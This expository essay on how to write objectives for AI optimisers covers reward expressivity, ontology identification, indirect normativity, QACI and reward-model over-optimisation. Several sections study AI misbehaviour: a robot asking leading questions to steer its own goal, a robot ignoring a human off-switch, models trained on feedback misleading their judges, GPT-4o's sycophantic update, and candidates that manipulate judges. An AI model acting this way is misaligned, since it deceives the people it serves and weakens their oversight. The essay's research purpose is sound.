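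Mathematicians came to accept Turing's definition of what a machine can compute partly because several very different definitions turned out to be equivalent. Definitions of intelligence have not converged in this way. They differ on Vastola's book, on whether speed matters, and on which of two agents is more intelligent. These differences are partly about what people want the word "intelligence" to mean, so no experiment can settle them.

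Someone with a 3-SAT solver can take one of these models without waiting for agreement, limit program length and running time, and search for a program that scores highly. The result will depend mainly on the environments, tasks and weights they put into the test, so choosing them already means describing what they want the machine to do.

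## Writing down a desired outcome

Anyone who gives a planner a desired outcome has to write it as an objective, a formal statement of what they want. Objectives usually take one of three forms, which the earlier two-lamp problem can illustrate.

| Form | What it judges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal test | The final state, which passes or fails | Both lamps are on after the last step |
| Sum of rewards | Each step, by the current state and the action | 10 points if both lamps are on at the end, minus 1 for each press |
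| Utility function over histories | The whole sequence of states and actions | 10 points if both lamps are on at the end and the person used both switches equally often |

A goal test treats all plans that pass as equally good and all plans that fail as equally bad. It cannot express that two presses are better than ten, or that leaving one lamp off is better than breaking both. Rewards and utilities can express these preferences because they are numbers. A 3-SAT solver can work with any of these forms if a computer can calculate the score within a fixed number of steps. To find the best plan, the user asks the solver for one that scores at least 8, then at least 9, and so on until no such plan exists. So the choice of form depends mainly on what the writer needs to express.

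Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare the numbers in a reward function to the words of a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the way rewards add up and the resulting ranking of policies, so two reward functions that rank all policies alike express the same goal.

Adding intermediate rewards can change the goal by accident. Suppose a runner wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, earns a point for every training run that is faster than the previous one. The best way to collect points is to alternate slow and fast runs forever. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that intermediate rewards don't change the goal if they measure changes in a single progress score, so that the runner loses as many points by slowing down as they gain by speeding up.

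### Tasks that no reward on single steps captures

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives, an idea called the reward hypothesis. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks have no reward function of the usual kind, which depends only on the most recent state and action.

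One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, and the designer accepts only the two policies that choose different actions in the two states. Imagine a robot that goes back and forth between two rooms and lights either a red or a blue lamp on each visit. The designer doesn't mind which room is red, as long as the other is blue. Let *x*<sub>r</sub> and *x*<sub>b</sub> be the total rewards for always choosing red or always choosing blue in the first room, and *y*<sub>r</sub> and *y*<sub>b</sub> the totals for the other room. The four policies then earn:

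- accepted: *x*<sub>r</sub> + *y*<sub>b</sub> and *x*<sub>b</sub> + *y*<sub>r</sub>
- rejected: *x*<sub>r</sub> + *y*<sub>r</sub> and *x*<sub>b</sub> + *y*<sub>b</sub>

Whatever rewards the designer chooses, the two accepted policies together earn exactly as much as the rejected ones, so some rejected policy will earn at least as much as an accepted one.

Tasks with no suitable reward function are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every environment, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. They also found a quick algorithm that constructs a suitable reward function for a given task or shows that none exists. However, the designer has to know the environment, because some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single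 function that works in both.

Giving the robot a memory solves the problem of the two rooms. If the state includes the last colour it chose, the reward can be 1 for switching colours and 0 for repeating one. A reward machine is a small device that keeps such a record and gives the rewards. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent that reaches a marketplace receives 1 if it has collected gold on the way and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that an agent can choose its actions optimally from the current state and a record of this kind, without the rest of the history.

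The writer still has to know what the agent should remember. Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot that should always move in the same direction, no matter which direction that is. With four directions there are about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup> possible sequences of 100 moves, but the robot only has to remember its first move. For a goal such as "treat the customers fairly", nobody has a list of the facts the agent should remember.

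### When rewards are enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences a reward function can express. They start from a person's preferences between histories, and between gambles that lead to different histories with given probabilities. A reward on single steps can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

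1. Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: someone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* also prefers *A* to *C*.
3. Independence: mixing *A* and *B* with the same third possibility, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: if *B* ranks between *A* and *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
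5. Temporal *γ*-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

Conditions 1 to 4 are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that they guarantee a utility function whose average ranks the gambles correctly. We can turn any such function over histories into rewards by setting the reward at each step equal to the change in utility. These rewards may depend on everything that happened before, but adding Condition 5 makes it possible to calculate them from the latest step alone.

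The designer with the two rooms violates condition 5, because blue is better in the second room if the first is red, and red is better if the first is blue. The condition allows an earlier step to shrink the difference between two continuations, but not to reverse it.

Hard limits can violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants as many trips as possible but allows no more than one complaint a day on average. Schedule *A* gives 10 trips and 1 complaint a day, and schedule *B* gives 12 trips and 2 complaints, so the firm prefers *A*. Now suppose it uses schedule *C*, with 8 trips and no complaints, on half of all days. Mixing *A* with *C* gives an average of 9 trips and 0.5 complaints a day, while mixing *B* with *C* gives 10 trips and 1 complaint. The firm now prefers the mixture with *B*.

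These conditions help clarify a dispute from 2021. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton claimed that a single reward can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues disagreed in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). A firm that can say how many trips are worth one complaint can use a single reward, but a firm with a strict limit on average complaints generally can't. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that anyone who writes a reward function rules out values that people cannot compare. For example, someone who finds no answer to how much justice a given amount of mercy is worth has to invent one to write the function.

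Skalse and Abate study another difficult class, which they call modal tasks, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024). These tasks concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot might have to remain able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever goes back.

Utility functions over histories can express everything that rewards on single steps can, and more, but they can't express every goal. Suppose a charity wants at least a 50% chance of reaching a village and doesn't care how much higher the chance is. A utility function has to value histories that reach the village above those that don't, so a 90% chance will always score better than 50%. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) use such a threshold to show that some goals depend on the probabilities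 themselves, not on any single history. They compared 17 ways of stating objectives and concluded that none is both more expressive than the rest and straightforward to optimise with current methods.

One of the 17 is linear temporal logic, whose formulas contain operators such as "always" and "eventually". A formula can express the requirement that a vase never break. If a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the vase at each step, the vase will almost certainly break eventually, so the policy scores 0, while a policy that never risks breaking it scores 1. If rewards counted for less the later they came, they would hardly distinguish the two policies. But a formula is either true or false of a history, so the logic cannot express that breaking one vase is better than breaking three.

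### Exact objectives that give no usable answer

An objective can be precise and still have no best policy. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent gets a reward only the first time it presses a button. The reward for pressing at step *t* is 1 − 1/*t*, which is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

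Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition on utility functions, which differs from Bowling and colleagues' condition of the same name, rules this out. If two histories agree for the first *n* steps, their utilities must get arbitrarily close as *n* grows. The button violates this because waiting forever is worth 0, but a history that agrees with it for a million steps and then includes a press is worth almost 1.

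Continuity guarantees a best policy by the following argument. There is an infinite list of policies whose values approach the highest possible value. Each step offers finitely many choices, so infinitely many policies on the list agree on the first step. Infinitely many of those also agree on the second step, and so on. Following these shared choices gives a single policy, and continuity ensures that it achieves the highest possible value. For the button, the same construction gives the policy of never pressing, which is worth 0.

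A bounded search avoids the problem by changing the question to which plan is best within the limit. That plan is always to press at the last step the solver considers, whether that is step 1,000 or step 1,000,000, so someone who sets the limit just to keep the formula small also decides when the agent will act. It would be better to decide how much loss is acceptable. For example, pressing at step 100 is within 0.01 of the highest possible value.

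Continuity also excludes some reasonable goals. "The vase never breaks" violates it, because a history where the vase breaks after a million steps differs sharply in value from one where it survives forever. This goal may still have a best policy, such as locking the vase away, because continuity guarantees an optimum but isn't necessary for one.

Other exact objectives fail because every plan gets the same score. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky considers an AI that is meant only to answer questions, with infinite negative utility for any other effect on the world. But any computer affects its surroundings. The moving parts of a hard drive, for example, exert a tiny gravitational pull on objects outside the room. Every plan therefore scores minus infinity, and the AI has no reason to prefer one to another. Whoever wrote the objective presumably meant "no important effects",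 but would then have to define "important".

### Finding diamonds in a learned model

So far the states have come with labels such as "lamp A is on". A model of the world that a machine learns for itself doesn't come with such labels. Yudkowsky's standard example is a machine meant to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is, roughly, carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Chemists could refine this definition to include surface atoms, which have fewer carbon neighbours, and to exclude lonsdaleite, a different crystal that also fits. A program would still face the harder problem of finding carbon atoms in a model that doesn't label them.

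The machine's model is a program that reproduces its observations, such as the images from its cameras. The model might represent the world as atoms, as fields, or as a mass of numbers, none of which stands for a particular object. It has no variable labelled "carbon", because the observations didn't include that label. To plan for more diamond, the machine needs a function that takes the model's internal state and returns the amount of diamond, and nobody knows which parts of the state this function should read. Researchers call the things a model represents as existing its ontology. They use the term "ontology identification" for the problem of finding what in the model corresponds to the words of the objective.

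The programmers could avoid the problem by writing the model themselves, with a variable for every atom, but their model might be wrong. If they had treated atoms as indivisible, the machine would later find that some carbon atoms have six neutrons and others seven or eight, and would need a rule for which ones count. They could instead define diamond by the reading on an instrument, but then the machine could tamper with the instrument, like the cleaning robot that held a photograph in front of its camera.

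Some researchers are more hopeful. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that many different minds will arrive at the same concepts because those concepts are the most useful for prediction. If so, a good model probably contains something close to our concept of carbon, and we only have to find it. Carbon is a favourable case, since chemistry depends on it. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argues that the boundaries of moral categories don't have this advantage. In his example, an AI rewarded for human smiles might make tiny molecular smiley faces. People find it obvious that these don't count, but the distinction may not improve the AI's predictions.

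In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc proposed a way to carry a utility function from an old model to a new one, where both have a finite number of states. The method translates each new state into probabilities over the old states it might correspond to, and each old state into probabilities over new ones. With a good pair of translations, acting in one model and then translating gives nearly the same result as translating first and then acting in the other. A computer can search for the pair that minimises the mismatch. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to, weighted by their probabilities.

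For example, suppose a robot's model of a corridor has four positions, with a charger at the last, and assigns a utility of 1 to being there and 0 to being anywhere else. The robot then learns that there are five positions. The ends of the new corridor might match the ends of the old one, while the new fourth position matches the old third with probability 3/4 and the old fourth with probability 1/4. The new fourth position, next to the charger, then has a utility of 0.25, although a robot there gets no electricity. Nobody chose this value, though it may be a sensible compromise.

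The method works best on small models with similar structures. It returns an answer even when there is no good match, so if a machine's objective refers to something that turns out not to exist, the search will still find the least bad translation and assign utilities based on it. Because the translation depends on how states behave, it cannot distinguish two things that behave alike but that people value differently, such as an original painting and a perfect copy.

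### An exact test that leaves out what matters

Even if every word in an objective has a definite meaning, the objective may leave out something the writer wants. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand language, so the owner identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the building.

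The owner could add a condition that their mother must be alive, but she might then survive with terrible injuries. Further conditions could cover injuries, the other people in the building, and so on. The Outcome Pump rejects only outcomes that fail the test, so the owner has to write each of these conditions into it. Yudkowsky argues that the owner wouldn't need to spell them out to a firefighter who shared their values, because the firefighter would already reject most of the bad ways to get someone out of a building.

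The harm from an omission depends on how the device searches. Suppose that without the pump, firefighters would rescue the mother with probability 1 in 1,000, and an explosion would throw her out with probability 1 in 100,000. If the test only requires her to be outside, the pump repeats the events until one of these happens, and about 99% of the time it will be the rescue. If the device instead searches for the outcome that puts her furthest from the building, it will select the explosion. A goal test combined with a random search may therefore do less harm than a score combined with a thorough search, even though the score contains more information. A 3-SAT solver falls in between, since it returns any solution that satisfies the formula, however unlikely or unusual.

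A search can sacrifice values left out of its objective when doing so improves the score. Suppose a city asks for the transport plan with the shortest average journey and forgets to mention parks. If building over every park would save one second per journey, the highest-scoring plan has no parks, because the score doesn't include their value. This is why Yudkowsky maintains that strongly optimising some human values doesn't ensure a good outcome overall.

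### Are human values too complex to write down, or only unfamiliar?

Yudkowsky holds that human values have many parts that don't follow from any short principle. A sentence such as "maximise happiness" seems short only because human listeners already know what happiness is and which ways of producing it would be horrible, so it leaves out most of what a machine would need to be told.

Others suspect that people have had little practice at writing such things down. Poe thought no machine could choose a chess move, but Shannon later described how one could. In the 2011 thread about 3-SAT, a participant expected to be able to write any property of interest as a function. Privacy is an example of progress on a vague value. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a definition called differential privacy. Roughly, a method of publishing statistics is private if adding or removing one person's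 record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>, or about 10% when *ε* = 0.1. Engineers can prove that a program meets this definition.

The values must also have some finite description. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which takes 2 bits to record, so people inherit at most about 6.2 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. But the genome contains instructions for growing a person, who then acquires values in a family and a culture, so having it would not give us a way to test whether an outcome fits those values.

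The chess analogy is also weaker than it looks, because we have no equivalent of checkmate for human values. Poe and Shannon agreed about what counted as winning, and Poe lacked only a method. Differential privacy is closer to what we need, but it covers only part of what people mean by privacy. For example, a study showing that smoking causes cancer can lead an insurer to charge a smoker more. This may feel intrusive, but the definition permits it because the study's conclusion would have been the same without that smoker's record.

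Legislators have been writing rules for thousands of years, and they still use words such as "reasonable", which judges have to interpret case by case. This suggests that desired outcomes are hard to define for reasons beyond lack of practice. Many particular values, like privacy, may have useful exact definitions that nobody has found yet, but a complete list of values that is safe to optimise without further judgement looks much harder to write. One alternative is to let a machine learn the objective from people, in which case the writer has to decide whose judgements count as evidence rather than describe good outcomes.

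### Safety specifications that a computer can check

A more modest aim is to write down only what an AI must not do. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
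- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

Suppose a factory's specification says that a robot arm must move slowly whenever a person is within 1 metre. The world model assumes that people walk at no more than 2 metres per second, that a sensor detects them within 0.1 seconds, and that the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to slow down. A person can come 0.8 metres closer during those 0.4 seconds. The verifier can therefore prove that the arm meets the specification if it is set to slow down when someone is 1.8 metres away.

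Critics, including Andrew Dickson in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), object that such a proof is about the model and not about the factory. If someone runs towards the arm at 4 metres per second, they cover 1.6 metres before the arm slows down and are then only 0.2 metres away. The person may be injured even though the theorem is still correct. Dickson argues that this objection is most serious for the largest dangers. To prove that an AI's advice will not help anyone create a dangerous virus, we would need far better models of biology, and of what people will do with the advice, than any that exist.

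Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as it is cautious. The factory's model could use 10 metres per second as people's top speed, which is faster than almost anyone can run. The arm would then have to start slowing down when someone is 5 metres away, which would reduce production somewhat but cover every ordinary case. The system can also compare the model's predictions with its sensor readings and switch to a simple backup controller when they don't match. The backup helps only if the mismatch appears before the harm is done.

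This answer works well where engineers can name the relevant quantities and limit them, such as speeds and distances. It works less well for an AI that talks to people, because nobody knows what quantity to limit to rule out manipulation. A cautious model of human behaviour would have to allow for almost any reaction to a sentence, so the verifier could approve hardly any sentences. The specification also has to refer to things in the world model, which raises the problem of ontology identification again, and it covers only the harms its writers thought of, which raises the problem of omitted values again.

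The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, backed the approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. In 2026 it remains a research programme, and nobody has published a world model and a safety specification broad enough for a general-purpose AI acting in the open world. The theory of objectives is also unfinished. Abel and Ho list eleven languages for stating goals, some incomplete, and leave open which rules a good one should satisfy. A fast 3-SAT algorithm would greatly help the verifier, but people would still have to write the specification and check by observation and experiment whether the world model is right.

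## Using human judgement as the test

People often recognise a good idea that they could not have described in advance. One participant in *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?* wanted to use this ability as the test for problems that nobody can formalise. The participant had recently thought of this as a way to make progress on friendly AI, and mentioned it in the thread because it would benefit greatly from a 3-SAT solver. It requires an upload, a program that simulates a particular person's brain. Another participant summarised the general method as having the solver find phrases that the upload would classify as insights.

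This test is definite even though nobody has defined "insight". A computer shows the simulated person a problem and a phrase, and records the person's verdict after, say, a minute of simulated thought. Cook's construction could turn the test into a formula in which only the letters of the phrase are left to choose. Nobody can yet simulate a human brain, but if a simulation took 10<sup>15</sup> steps for each second of thought, the formula would have to describe 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> steps for the full minute.

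As safeguards, the proposal would require the phrases to be short, and the solver would return the 100,000 highest-rated ones in random order for a team to review and discuss. Because the upload would rate each phrase separately, the solver could not optimise the list as one long persuasive text. The list could also combine the top 10,000 phrases from each of ten uploads, so that phrases exploiting one person's quirks would not fill it.

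The other participant still feared that many of the phrases would be "mindhacks", which manipulate the judge instead of informing them, and expected harder problems to carry more risk. The reply was that people can also talk themselves into bad ideas just by thinking about a problem, so the method, with the safeguards, seemed no worse than ordinary thinking.

That reply understates how much harder a solver searches than a person does. Someone who had a new idea every second for 50 years would have about 1.6 billion ideas, fewer than 2<sup>31</sup>. There are about 10<sup>143</sup> strings of 100 letters and spaces. Most are gibberish, but if English carries about one bit of information per letter, roughly 2<sup>100</sup> of them are plausible phrases. Returning the top 100,000 phrases instead of only the best weakens the selection by only 17 bits, so every phrase on the list would still be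 among the best 1 in 2<sup>83</sup>. The length limit weakens it more, because each letter removed halves the number of plausible phrases. Using ten uploads helps against individual quirks but not against weaknesses that all people share.

The genie in *The NP genie* also relies on human judgement, but Aaronson stipulates that its evidence is ordinary and convinces every competent person without requiring them to trust the genie. A solver that tests only the reader's reaction doesn't guarantee evidence of this kind.

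### Defining value by what someone would conclude

Someone who distrusts a judge's first reaction could use the conclusion the judge would reach after long reflection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of approach indirect normativity. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned it into a mathematical goal, which has three steps:

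1. Write down a mathematical model of one person's brain.
2. Describe an imaginary environment in which this person can reflect for centuries, with powerful computers to help.
3. Define *U* as the utility function the person eventually settles on.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares *U* to the number of primes below 2<sup>2<sup>100</sup></sup>, which is easy to define but far too large to count. Mathematicians can still estimate that number, because a theorem implies that about one in 8.8 × 10<sup>29</sup> numbers in that range is prime. Similarly, an AI could start with rough conclusions about *U* and improve them later, without having to simulate centuries of thought. For instance, it could conclude that the person would almost certainly not decide to have everyone killed.

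The imaginary person receives no messages from the AI, so the AI cannot talk them into a convenient answer. This protection weakens if the person uses the computers to predict what the AI will do with each possible *U*, because the AI's behaviour then influences how they deliberate.

Critics have said that people might as well solve the problem themselves as hand it to imaginary copies. But the copies have more time, which matters if people have to specify a goal before they have settled the philosophical questions. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, the proposal was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

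*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the choices in steps 1 and 2 are really ethical choices. For example, a modeller might leave out hunger because it makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, but the capacity to suffer hunger is also part of what makes people care about others. Someone must also choose the person and the length of the deliberation, and few people have useful intuitions about whether 100 years would give a better answer than 500.

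These choices would matter little if almost everyone reached the same conclusion given enough time. The blog post describes this as possible but too uncertain to stake the future on. Treating the result as a definition of value also raises a problem, because people outside the imaginary environment can describe ways the deliberation might go wrong, such as the person becoming obsessed or deranged. If those outcomes would be mistakes, "good" must mean something other than "what this person ends up endorsing".

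### Finding a person in a mathematical universe

Step 1 has a further difficulty if we record someone's behaviour and define the person as the shortest program that reproduces the recordings. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, points out that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person will be essentially that description. The program would simulate the whole universe and then locate the person in it. A brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> connections, so describing it directly could take at least that many bits, whereas specifying one place and time in the observable universe takes only about 800 bits, even at the smallest scales physicists consider meaningful.

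Such a program reproduces what the person did, but it has no input for showing them an imaginary library, so we can't use it to find out what they would conclude after a century there. Christiano sees a similar hazard if an agent with far greater resources is simulating the person. The shortest program might then pick out the simulated person, and that agent could decide what the person does next.

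A later proposal, question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), refers to computer files to avoid having to describe a person. It comes from Orthogonal, a research organisation that plans to write a formal goal and separately design an AI that pursues any formal goal it receives. Before the AI starts, a person receives a file containing a question and later saves a file containing an answer. The goal depends on what the answer file would have contained if the question had been different. Orthogonal considers files connected to a human easier to specify than diamonds, which a machine would first have to identify in its model of physics.

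Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, build up the definition roughly as follows:

1. Consider all possible starting states of a universe, with more weight on simple ones.
2. In each universe, look for pairs of programs. One splits a state of the world into the question file and everything else, and the other puts the two back together. Simple, fast programs get more weight.
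3. Replace the question file with another of the same length, such as a request for a good scoring of actions, and leave everything else unchanged.
4. Follow the altered world forwards until an answer file with the right digital signature appears.
5. Read the answer as a formula that scores the AI's possible actions, and combine the scores from all the universes and file locations.

The formula in the answer can send new questions, so someone who has only a day can pass unfinished work to another imaginary version of that day. Short deliberations can then be combined into a long one. Two more files, one made before the question and one after it, help identify our own world. They might include the AI's code and a copy of Wikipedia.

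Finding the question file is difficult. If a backup program has copied it to another disk, a pair of programs that replaces only the copy satisfies step 2, but the person still reads the old question. The definition works only if such cases get little weight in the final score. An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, says that the program for extracting a file would return "garbage" in the vast majority of other worlds. It expresses the hope that the successful cases would outweigh this noise, but does not prove that they would.

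| Part of QACI | Status in Leake and Persson's version |
|---|---|
| Weights for possible universes | Sketched with a universal quantum computer, but uncomputable |
| Finding and replacing the files | A formula exists, but nobody has shown that it finds the right files |
| The signature | Leake and Persson list requirements, such as being too expensive for the AI to compute but affordable for people |
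| Combining the scores | A simple average or a bargaining rule, not yet settled |
| The AI that pursues the score | Assumed |

Neither QACI nor indirect normativity gives a 3-SAT solver a test it can run, because both refer to computations that nobody could carry out. Both need an AI that can reason about such computations, and that AI needs a prior and a way of making decisions before it can work out what the imaginary person would say. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano left open the possibility that people could delegate decision theory to an AI too. But the AI's first guesses would still depend on what its programmers gave it.

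### Learning the objective from behaviour

Other researchers would rather have machines learn from real people what people want. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) compares this to how children learn values, but warns that a machine may try to influence which values it learns.

Suppose a gardening robot will adopt whichever goal its owner names. If the owner says "dig", the robot can earn 4 points by digging. If the owner says "leave it wild", it can earn 10 points by doing nothing. An honest question leads to each answer half the time, so the robot expects 7 points. A leading question that always produces "leave it wild" earns 10, so the robot asks the leading question. Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids this problem. Adding 6 points whenever the owner says "dig" would make the robot indifferent, because both answers would then earn 10. The robot would gain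 nothing by influencing the answer, but it would also have no reason to seek a truthful one.

In a different design, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the machine's objective is to satisfy people's actual preferences. It does not know these at first, and people's behaviour is evidence about them. The answer to the robot's question no longer determines the goal. If the owner is equally likely to want either garden, and the wrong one is worth nothing, a leading question gives the robot no information about which one the owner wants. The robot's best choice after asking it is to leave the garden wild, which is worth 5 points on average. Asking the honest question is worth 7, so the robot asks it.

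Uncertainty also gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off, as Russell and colleagues showed with a game in 2016. Suppose a robot thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 points and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 points on average. Waiting for a person who allows the action only when it is good is worth 8 points on average. But if the person decides wrongly with probability *r*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*r*, so the robot does better by ignoring the person when *r* is more than 1/3. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting, even if its certainty comes from a mistake in its model.

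Learning preferences from behaviour therefore depends on a model of how people make mistakes. When a chess player loses, an observer could conclude that the player wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Both explanations fit the same moves. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem, because some absurd ways of dividing behaviour into preferences and mistakes are about as simple as the sensible ones.

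The learning query has the same limitation. A program that predicts what people do need not contain a separate part for what they want, just as a learned model of physics need not label carbon. If we force the program to have a part labelled "utility", the solver may fill that part with anything that improves the predictions. People can add assumptions about human error, or ask direct questions, but they have to decide how far to trust the answers.

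### What selection does to a fallible judge

Even a judge who is right on average becomes less reliable when a search uses the judge's scores to select candidates. Suppose each candidate has a true value *V*, and the judge scores it *S* = *V* + *E*, where *E* is the judge's error. Let *V* and *E* be independent standard normal variables, so that each averages 0 and lies between −1 and 1 about two thirds of the time.

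The highest of 1,000 standard normal values is about 3.24 on average. The scores are √2 times as spread out, so the best score is about 4.6 on average. Since *V* and *E* contribute equally to the variation in scores, on average half of any score comes from each. The winning candidate is therefore worth only about 2.3, whereas a perfect judge would have found one worth about 3.24.

This is still a good result, and it improves with more candidates. The search does much worse if large errors are more common than large true values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. When *E* has a sufficiently heavy tail and *V* does not, a very high score is almost always due to error, and the winner's average true value falls back towards that of a randomly chosen candidate.

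A variation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 manipulates the judge into giving it a score of 100, that these candidates have an average true value of 0, and that all other candidates are as before.

| Number of candidates | Winner's average value without manipulation | Chance that a manipulative candidate is present | Winner's average value with manipulation |
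|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1% | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 63% | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | over 99.99% | Almost 0 |

Someone who tried this method with 100 candidates would probably notice no problem. But a 3-SAT solver in effect considers every candidate up to a given size, so manipulative candidates would win if any existed.

### Over-optimising real judges

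Developers of language models face a mild form of this problem. They ask people which of two answers is better, then train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict these choices. They use the reward model's scores to select answers or to train the language model further.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when a search relies too heavily on such a network. Asking people to rate every answer would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, selected answers that the smaller models scored highly, and scored those answers with the gold model. As the search became stronger, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

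For a search that picks the best of *n* answers, they found that the improvement in the gold score roughly followed the formula

*d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d*<sup>2</sup> = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Here *d* measures how far the search moves from the language model's usual answers, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. With the illustrative values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the gold score is highest at *d* = 2.5, or choosing from about 1,400 answers. At *d* = 5, or about 200 billion answers, the improvement is gone. Independent normal errors would not produce such a decline, so the errors must have been larger or more harmful among the highest-scoring answers. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline.

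Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In 2024 Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty may not help if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to its original behaviour, without becoming more useful. The open reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, which is reassuring for ordinary use. However, measurements on typical answers can miss rare answers that only a stronger search would find.

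People are fallible judges too. In an experiment published in 2024 by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, people had a few minutes to judge a language model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks. The researchers trained the model on human feedback, but did not train it to deceive. After the training, judges accepted its answers more often, although it was no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers increased by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs.

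A similar failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and that the update's changes had together weakened the signal that limited flattery. Users who tried the update before its release had generally liked it, so OpenAI's trials also relied on the kind of judgement that the model had been trained to please.

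### Limiting the search

If strong selection makes a fallible judge dangerous, one remedy is to select less strongly. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantiliser, which needs a trusted distribution of candidates, such as plans that competent people might write. It ranks the candidates by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

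The guarantee takes two lines to prove. If the trusted distribution produces a candidate *x* with probability *p*(*x*), the quantiliser picks *x* with probability at most *p*(*x*)/*q*, because it spreads its choice over a fraction *q* of the original probability. For any harm *c*(*x*) ≥ 0, it follows that

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

With *q* = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times the baseline. If competent people would propose a disastrous plan once in a million, the quantiliser picks one at most once in 10,000. Nobody has to describe the disasters in advance, and the bound holds even if the judge rates disastrous plans highly.

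In the example with manipulative candidates, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 picks one of them only 1% of the time, and its choice is worth about 1.87 on average. Picking the highest score among 100,000 candidates gives almost nothing. If no candidate were manipulative, however, the quantiliser would do worse because of its caution, getting about 1.88 where picking the highest score would get 3.10.

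Repeated use raises the risk. A quantiliser with a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a disastrous plan has almost a 10% chance of picking at least one in 1,000 independent uses. If it chooses each of ten successive steps separately with *q* = 0.01, the limit on the whole plan's risk can rise from 100 to 100<sup>10</sup> times the baseline. The guarantee also depends on the trusted distribution, and a language model that imitates competent people may produce harmful plans more often than they do.

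The safeguard in the 2011 proposal resembles a quantiliser because it returned 100,000 phrases in random order instead of the best one. But if the trusted distribution consists of all strings of 100 letters and spaces, the top 100,000 are a fraction of about 10<sup>−138</sup>, so the quantiliser's bound on harm is 10<sup>138</sup> times the baseline, which is too weak to be useful. Drawing phrases from human writing and accepting the top 1% would give a meaningful bound, but would rarely produce an insight that people were very unlikely to have on their own.

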